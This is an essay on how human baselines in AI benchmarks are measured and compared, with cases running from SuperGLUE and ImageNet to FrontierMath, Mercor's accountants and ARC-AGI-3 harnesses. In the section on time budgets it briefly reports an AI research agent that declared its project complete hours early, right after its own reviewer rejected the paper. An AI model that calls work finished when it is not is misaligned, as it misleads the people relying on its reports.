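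Many benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% of the 445 compared results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Therefore, at least half of the papers with a human baseline used neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests for their comparisons.

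These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

### "Superhuman" language understanding

SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019, is an example of poor practice in human baselines. By 2023, the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the tasks, and the human baseline ranked eighth overall. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

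On BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the whole set. On two other tasks, people saw 16.6% and 21.4% of the test set. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Pay was not reported for MultiRC, a reading task. People got 18.2% of its answers wrong, and the best system scored 7.8 points higher than they did.

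Some of the answer keys were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer marked correct is yes. Another key lists "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect.

Testing people on a random sample of the questions makes their score less precise but does not favour the systems. On BoolQ, people scored 89% on 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The best system's 92.4% lies within that margin, so the result does not show whether the system or people did better. Low pay and errors in the answer key are more serious faults because they can push the human score down. A careful reader loses a point for disagreeing with a wrong answer in the key, but a system trained on similar data may have learned the habits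 of the people who wrote the key, including their mistakes.

Human scores also benefited from majority voting. On most of the tasks, several people answered each question and the designers counted the majority's answer, which is usually more accurate than one person's. On a task about word meanings, they averaged individual scores instead, so that baseline describes an individual rather than a small group.

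Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but they also made clear that nobody had shown people to be better. The leading systems on SuperGLUE were trained specifically for its tasks. Current systems are far more capable than those and the systems in the four cases below. The cases are still useful because in each one, someone re-examined or remeasured a well-known human baseline.

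### ImageNet: one trained annotator

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories and could name five for each image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five was right.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers, estimates human error from tests of two people it calls expert annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images.

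Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, which allows a direct comparison.

| Who labelled the 204 shared images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Second annotator | 11.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 4.9% |
| First annotator | 5.4% |
| Either annotator right | 2.4% |

Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the difference between the two annotators mainly to practice. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking a category on the list, a mistake that becomes less common with experience. This explanation is plausible, but two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from a difference in ability or patience. The task also requires some unusual knowledge, since more than 120 of the categories are dog breeds. The first annotator's most common difficulty was telling similar kinds of animal apart.

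Later researchers mostly remembered the first annotator's error rate of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, which is 0.16 percentage points lower, and called it the first published instance of surpassing people in this contest. However, the annotator labelled 1,500 images, so chance in the choice of images alone means the annotator's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. This range does not include differences between people. The paper did warn that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

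For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year on a more careful comparison of models with five trained people. They first relabelled 40,000 images so that a photograph with several objects could have several correct answers. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. People were still ahead on the 590 categories that are objects rather than, for example, animals. The result was close to a tie, five years after programs had supposedly won a comparison that used different rules and a different person.

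According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning program's error rate had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, and the contest then dropped this task. The textbook still gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%, which is literally accurate. On the version that allows several correct answers, the best models later exceeded 97%, and *When does dough become a bagel?* found that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes. With so few errors left, the quality of the answer key affects the result as much as the choice of people does.

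### Switchboard: two laboratories, two human error rates

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers, and CallHome is a similar collection of calls between friends and relatives. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate for transcribing conversational speech. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) traced the figure to a "personal communication" but could not find its actual source. Their employer, Microsoft, already paid a company to transcribe speech every week, so they added the test recordings to one week's batch without comment. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. Microsoft's system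 made slightly fewer errors than these professionals.

IBM's researchers doubted the new figure and measured again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, listen to the recordings three or four times. A senior transcriber checked the results.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
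|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Average of IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system reached "human parity" by Microsoft's human figures but not by IBM's. The two companies' Switchboard figures differ partly because IBM reported the result of its best transcriber. The weakest of IBM's three transcribers had an error of 6.1% before checking, worse than Microsoft's figure. On CallHome, however, even the worst unchecked transcript had an error of 8.7%, still better than Microsoft's figure, so the choice of transcriber cannot explain the gap. Saon and colleagues found that their best transcriber missed far fewer words.

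Neither laboratory made an obvious mistake. Microsoft wanted to know how well professionals do in their ordinary work, while IBM was interested in how well people can do with great care. Microsoft gave its professionals the same short audio clips as its system. In response to IBM's result, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) raised the question of "where to draw the line on human effort". The amount of effort makes a large difference. On another set of calls, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription.

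The Switchboard test also favoured the systems because 36 of its 40 speakers appeared in their training data, an advantage that no human baseline could correct. IBM's system did much worse on CallHome, and Saon and colleagues attribute this partly to its training data, which consisted almost entirely of calls like those in Switchboard.

### Translation: sentences and whole documents

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that a system translated news from Chinese into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al.) defines "parity" as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of the human and machine translations.

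This definition is clear and easy to test, but failing to find a difference does not show that two things are equal. In a test with 20 head-to-head judgments, the human translation could win 14 and lose 6, and the difference would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. Parity under this definition is therefore easier to reach in a smaller test. The original study was large and careful, so its size was not the main problem.

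In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that the original judges, who had rated single sentences, had seen too little of each text. They showed professional translators the same human and machine translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles, and asked which was better. When the translators compared the meaning with the Chinese original, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 single-sentence judgments that had a winner, which is not significantly different from half. For whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a significant majority.

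One of the articles was about an app for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in the same article. A judge will notice the inconsistency when reading the whole article, but may accept any of these names when shown only one sentence.

The experiment had only four judges for each question, and they often disagreed. Besides text length, it differed from the original study in using professional translators instead of online workers, and in asking them to choose between two translations instead of scoring each one. But these differences cannot explain why the same kind of judge, using the same method, favoured the human translation more when shown a whole article. When judging only the quality of the English, they preferred the human version even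 in single sentences, by 106 to 66.

Another weakness was that some of the "Chinese" texts in the test had been translated from English. On the texts originally written in Chinese, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) found a significant difference in favour of the human translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and Neubig, 2020) found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations, and attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation's design. The original team had followed what the field considered best practice, so a checklist based on it would have passed their study.

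### GPT-4's bar exam: four comparison groups

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, so the figure depended on a conversion chart from another source. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the chart came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, and that Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the choice.

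Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and changed only the people he compared it with.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's approximate percentile |
|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th |
| July candidates | 68th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th |

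Suppose 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. If GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, those 62 include all 30 who failed and 32 of the 70 who passed. It therefore outscores about 46% of those who passed.

VnExpress reports that the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's lower percentile. The figures for the last two groups do depend on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. But the dispute is mainly about which group to use, and that depends on the question. GPT-4's reported score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so no percentile is needed to judge whether it could pass. A comparison with practising lawyers should use people who passed. February candidates are hard to justify as the comparison group for either purpose.

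GPT-4's bar exam score was uncertain, as well as its percentile. Essays make up half of the exam, and the people who marked GPT-4's essays compared them with sample answers instead of using the official marking guide. The reported essay score would put GPT-4 at only about the 15th percentile among people who passed. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost the same result as the original researchers, but he found that the score depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a minimal prompt and 79.5% with an elaborate one.

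### How far the reviews support scepticism

These four cases are not a random sample, because famous claims are more likely to be retested. They show that a published human figure can be badly unstable, but not how often this happens. The review of 115 baselines covers many more studies, but it assesses their methods without repeating their measurements. A baseline that fails several checklist items may still be close to what a better study would find.

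The corrections also do not all favor people. More careful transcription made people look better, and so did showing judges whole articles. But the well-known ImageNet figure came from the stronger of two annotators, so weighting both equally would have made the program look better. Because baselines do not always understate human performance, it would be a mistake to reduce every published claim about AI by a fixed amount.

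Fixing these faults would not produce a neutral baseline. Microsoft and IBM could document their transcribers, instructions and uncertainty perfectly and still report 11.3% and 6.8%, because Microsoft measured ordinary work and IBM measured very careful work. If researchers followed a good checklist, readers would know which kind of work a baseline measured.

### What a careful baseline costs

A designer might reply that most benchmarks lack the time and money to meet such standards. The two sets of calls that IBM used last 3.7 hours in total, and transcribing them took each person roughly 44 to 52 hours before any checking. ImageNet's annotators averaged about one image a minute, so labelling the full test set of 100,000 images would take one person nearly 1,700 hours. Collecting as many judgments of eight-sentence articles as of single sentences means paying for about eight times as much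 reading. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many answers.

These costs are a good reason to test people on a sample, as the designers of SuperGLUE and ImageNet did. They are a weaker reason for omitting details of pay, recruitment or uncertainty, since designers already have most of that information and can report it quickly. A decisive check can also be cheap. The study that compared sentences with whole articles paid nine translators about $1,700 in total, far less than it costs to develop a translation system.

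Reporting standards do not require every benchmark to have a perfect human baseline. Bean and colleagues accept that benchmark designers will sometimes have to make practical trade-offs, and ask them to explain each checklist item they skip. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to leave out the human baseline if the report explains why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

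How rigorous a baseline needs to be also depends on the claim it supports. Testing two colleagues for an afternoon may be enough to check whether the instructions make sense and people can do the tasks at all. A developer that wants to announce that its system is better than human experts should pay for enough experts to support that claim, or make a weaker one.

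## Experiments that change who the humans are and what they may use

Even a careful human baseline depends on whom the researchers test, whether they score people individually or as a group, and how much time and help they allow. Some experiments vary one of these conditions directly, while others record enough detail for a reader to recalculate the human score under a different rule.

### One person or several

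ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Epoch AI reports an average human score of 60%, and also that each evaluation task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The same test can produce both figures. Suppose ten people try ten puzzles, and a different group of four fails each one. The average is 60% and each puzzle has been solved by six people, but there may be nobody who scored above 60%.

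For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people, mostly in San Diego. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62%. The researchers then dropped every candidate task that fewer than two people had solved.

The claim that people solved 100% of the tasks therefore follows from the admission rule. The designers removed the tasks that people did not solve, so the claim would be true regardless of the participants' ability. The rule was also lenient, since solving one grid was enough even if a task had several.

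Hard tasks could also get into the benchmark by luck. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, says about nine or ten people tried each task on average. If only one person in five can solve a task and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8⁹ − 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 56%.

The average also depends on how it is calculated. On the remaining tasks, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, but the average success rate per task was 75%. This difference can arise when more people try the harder tasks. For example, if two people try an easy task and both succeed, and eight try a hard one and four succeed, the average is 60% over attempts and 75% over tasks.

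All these averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever a participant looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, and the $5 bonus gave participants a reason to leave hard puzzles for easier ones.

The average measures how well a typical participant did, while the two-person rule shows designers that the tasks are possible. *H-ARC* (2024) reported a figure of the second kind for the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Ten people tried each task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. *H-ARC* took this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any of the tasks, and noted that the figure would probably rise with more people or more attempts.

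That makes the 100% figure a poor target for a system. A system that scored 85%, the threshold for the ARC Prize competition's $700,000 grand prize, would be far above the average participant but still below 100%. Since no system can score more than 100%, comparing a system with that figure could never show that it is better than people.

The human figures for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also cannot be compared with each other. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people attempted ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. Comparing 98% with ARC-AGI-2's 100% could suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is easier for people, although its designers made it harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps a two-person rule but requires both people to solve the whole task.

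Majority voting is a more modest way of combining people's answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people online and collected three to five answers to each question. The questions came from existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading and the detection of deception. They also had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and used its most common answer.

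| Questions | Individuals | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tests together | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |

Voting added about six points overall and did not change which side was ahead. On Hidden Agenda, it put the majority ahead, but by only one question out of 60.

### Teams of mathematicians

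FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams of four or five people had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their own team. The three best teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000.

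| | Competition score | Reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 30% |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-medium | 22% | 37% |

The model solved five problems and the average team solved between four and five, so the model's lead was less than one problem. The best team solved six, or about 26%. Together, the teams solved eight different problems, including all five that the model solved.

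Epoch AI considers the any-team figure too generous because it gives humans eight chances at each problem and the model only one. But it considers the average a little too low because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. It therefore estimates human performance on these problems at about 20% to 30%.

The last column also adjusts for difficulty, because problems from the hardest of three tiers made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier, which raised the human range to 30–52%. But it doubts the method, which gives the model 37% when the model scored only 19% on the full benchmark.

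Epoch AI suspects that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers. The small number of problems makes this worse, because only three of the 23 came from the middle tier, which has 40% of the weight in the full benchmark. Each of those three was therefore worth about 13 points, so one lucky solution could change the conclusion.

Time was also short, with just under one person-hour per problem for a team of five. Survey respondents had worked for about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would have done much better with more time.

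Models have improved a lot since then. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The competition included no Tier 4 problems, so its human figures do not apply to that tier.

### Expertise and web access

For GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. Guessing among the four options on each question would score 25%, so web access did little to make up for the non-experts' lack of training.

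Xu and colleagues' online participants, who were not chosen for scientific skill, averaged 38.3% on questions from the same benchmark. This suggests that skill and web access together helped people outside the field very little on these questions. It does not show that the online participants knew more than the skilled non-experts, because they answered a different selection of questions under different conditions.

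Sources disagree about the expert baseline. OpenAI cites 70%. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for the Diamond set, the 198 most challenging questions, while other descriptions give 65% for the larger collection those questions came from. There is no reason to expect experts to score the same on both sets.

GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% in Xu and colleagues' test, so whether it beats the experts depends on whether their baseline is 65% or 70%. But it answered only 88 of the questions, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, so neither conclusion would be justified. The choice of baseline no longer matters for the newest models. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 26 points above the higher baseline.

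### Hours and days

RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning research tasks at several time budgets. The agents led when both sides had two hours, but the experts led when both had more time.

Later agents are much stronger, but the pattern has not disappeared. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that have no known best solution, such as making software run faster. It rated each agent's best solution so far using Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

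They compared the agents with the simple strategy of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. If one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m*, the best of all *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), or odds of *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of ten to one, a gain of 400 points.

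Liu and colleagues tested four agents on 14 problems. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in computing, so they were making good use of their earlier work. At the largest computing budgets, all four gained less, and starting new attempts would have added more than continuing the old one.

The strongest people did not slow down in this way. In one programming contest, Liu and colleagues compared contestants' past submissions with those of two agents that had run for up to 72 hours. The agents' progress flattened, while the contestants kept improving for days. The top ten contestants overtook both agents. However, the top ten in such a contest are not typical programmers, and if Liu and colleagues chose them by final rank, they also picked people who had improved late.

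Equal deadlines may not produce equal effort either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents spent less than half of each project's budget for running the model. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. A person might have used those hours to improve the paper. In such cases, the score reflects when the agent stopped as well as what it could have done in the full time.

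### Twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reports a test of 12 licensed accountants by Mercor, an American company. They completed four month-end closes, in which accountants check and finish a company's books for the month. For each one, they had to find figures in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table.

The accountants averaged about 37%, and individual results ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, and other recent leading models scored at or near 100%. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the accountants' average, in spring 2025.

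With only 12 accountants, the average is imprecise. If their scores typically differed from the mean by 25 points, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, far too small to account for the 63-point gap. But the model's 20 attempts covered only four tasks, so they are weak evidence that it would also be perfect on a fifth.

The human score was low in large part because of the tasks. The task writers had originally designed them to make AI models fail, with realistic but easily missed requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin much of the answer. They had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants scored 37%, between the two predictions. Mercor calls them junior, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience.

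The accountants also worked without colleagues to consult or any history with the company, both of which they would normally have. Barton warns that the test left out client communication and other unstructured work, and that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable.

Mercor had simplified the tasks for the study, so a perfect score on four simplified tasks is not a perfect score on the benchmark. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on the full set of 160 tasks. The 37% should not be compared with this figure because it comes from the simplified tasks.

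Mercor sells evaluation data and supplies experts who train AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. The company benefits if developers conclude that old benchmarks are too easy and that new ones from experts are needed. This incentive is a good reason to have the experiment repeated independently, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

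### People with AI assistance

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI would help the accountants. It abandoned that comparison because the models alone scored perfectly, so accountants using AI could not have scored higher.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models to answer biology questions with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models made the novices about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet.

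The interval is wide because the study was small. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people who had scientific or technical training typically did one coding task each, under one condition. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

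Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, and a novice would sometimes have scored higher by simply submitting the model's answers. An assisted person's score therefore depends partly on how well the person uses the model, and does not measure the best the two could achieve together.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem. On the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident, unassisted people scored 28.4%. When they could see the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they scored 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions rather than catching mistakes. People gained 17 points on questions the model got right and five points on those it got wrong, and the five-point gain could be due to chance.

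Better scores on written questions may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices with and without language models in a physical laboratory and reports a gap between benchmark performance and practical usefulness for novices. The procedures also proved considerably harder for the novices than the study's planners had expected.

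An "unaided" score may depend on what the participants were doing just before the test, so taking AI away does not necessarily restore their earlier baseline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5. After 12 problems, the GPT-5 group lost the assistant without warning, and both groups were given three more. The GPT-5 group did worse on these and gave up more readily than the people who had worked alone throughout. The problems were much simpler than those in most benchmarks, and the test came immediately after the assistance, so it does not show a lasting effect.

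The effect of pay on human scores remains untested. ARC-AGI-2's designers paid for each solved task and Epoch AI gave prizes, while Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-task participants by the hour, with no bonus for good results. They argue that this left little reason to cheat with a forbidden language model. To measure the effect of pay, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different payment rules and give them the same questions.

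### Which choices matter most

The sizes of these effects are only roughly comparable, because they come from different benchmarks.

| Change to the human side | Benchmark | Effect on the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote instead of individuals | Xu and colleagues' eight tests | 43.5% to 49.9% |
| The AI's two likeliest answers shown | Questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident | 28.4% to 38.3% |
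| Any team instead of the average team | FrontierMath competition | 19% to 35% |
| Experts instead of non-experts with the web | GPQA | 34% to 65% or 70% |
| At least two solvers instead of the average person | ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% to 100% |
| Language models as well as the internet | Biology questions | About four times as accurate |

Expertise, access to AI and counting any success have the largest effects, while majority voting has a much smaller effect. The experiments on time do not give a comparable figure, but extra time reversed the ranking of people and agents on RE-Bench and in the programming contest.

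Unlike the other large effects, counting any success changes only the calculation. Experts can answer more GPQA questions than non-experts, and novices produce better answers with a language model, but the ARC-AGI-2 participants' performance was the same whether the designers reported 100% or 60%. This choice is therefore the easiest to check, provided the designers publish each person's results.

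Tools can even change whether experts outscore novices. Experts beat non-experts who had web access by 31 points on GPQA, but novices with language models beat experts without them on most of the biology benchmarks that both groups took.

Some models lead unassisted people by enough that a change of reference group would not erase the lead. GPT-6 Astra is well above both expert baselines on GPQA, and Claude Opus 5 beat the best of the 12 accountants. Both leads could disappear if people may use the same model, since they could match its score by copying its answers. Claude Opus 5's score was perfect, so no group of accountants, however expert or well equipped, could have done better on those four tasks. To find out whether people with more time, colleagues or AI would outperform it, Mercor would need tasks on which the model still makes mistakes.

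## Experiments that change the system's tools, harness or scoring

Changes on the system's side of a comparison can also decide who is ahead. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares the number of moves a system makes in games with the number that people needed. On the same set of games, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

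### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until she acts, so quick reflexes do not help. Nobody tells her what the controls do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine what she learned on earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures to test how well a player learns rather than what she already knows.

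In San Francisco, 486 members of the public tested 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt without any briefing. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is true because of the rule for admitting games, and it does not describe a typical player.

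### How the score uses people's moves

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The human baseline is the middle person's count, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. A system that completes the level gets this score:

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took. A level the system does not complete scores zero.

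Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 60 actions, so the baseline is 30. A system that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or about 56%. A system that takes 30 scores 100%. One that takes 25 would score 144%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. (*VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual games, gives the official formula in this form. The original paper prints a version that applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.)

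Other reasonable rules would give the same play a different score. If the score were not squared, the system that took 40 actions would get 75%. ARC Prize at first used the second-best person's action count as the baseline. Here that would be 24 actions, giving the system 36%. ARC Prize switched to the middle person in April 2026, partly because a single lucky choice early in a level could set a baseline that few players could match.

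ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines a game's score as the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the last level counts five times as much as the first, and a system that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

A score of 100% therefore means matching the median successful player on every level, which is much better than the average player does. People who give up on a level are left out of its baseline, while a system that fails gets zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

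The rule also counts only moves in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move without penalty. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so people would be far ahead on a benchmark that scored players by cost.

The formula can also work without a human baseline. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the same squared formula to a set of mazes, but replaces the human baseline with 70% of the maximum number of steps allowed, which it calls "a pragmatic reference threshold, not a calibrated human baseline". Researchers can use such a threshold to rank systems, but they need a baseline measured on people to support a claim about human parity.

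### Two harnesses on one day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for each setting of the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
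| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, this harness replaces older material with a summary ("compaction").

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points, and turning reasoning off gave a better result than setting it to low. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of one another. ARC Prize says it uses a single run, so the difference between 99.9% and 98.6% may be luck. The difference between the harnesses is much larger, with the lowest Provider Adapter score 34 points above the highest Standard score.

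OpenAI had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

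### Which figure describes the model?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

The original paper was more critical of harnesses, arguing that a harness designed for these games measures its designer's ingenuity. Its example was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% either way. The paper concluded that the benefit of such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the paper says the designers targeted, so the example suggests that the benefit carries over to some new games but not others.

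OpenAI replies that its two settings are general. It uses them in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, and it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The objection to game-specific harnesses therefore does not apply to the Provider Adapter. OpenAI benefits commercially if evaluators adopt its recommended interface, but ARC Prize ran both tests itself, and neither organisation disputes the numbers.

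ARC Prize's stronger argument is that if every company uses its own memory features, a difference between two scores may come from the features or from the models. But giving every model the same harness does not make the test neutral. A model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more than other models when the harness discards that reasoning, just as adults who cannot program gain little from a Python interpreter.

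ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information, which may be true of the instructions. But the human test was closer to the Provider Adapter in one respect, because the human players did not have to forget their plans after each move and continue from notes. They also had no scratch pad, as ARC Prize points out when discussing another harness that let Astra run its own code. Neither of Astra's two main scores comes from conditions that fully match the human ones.

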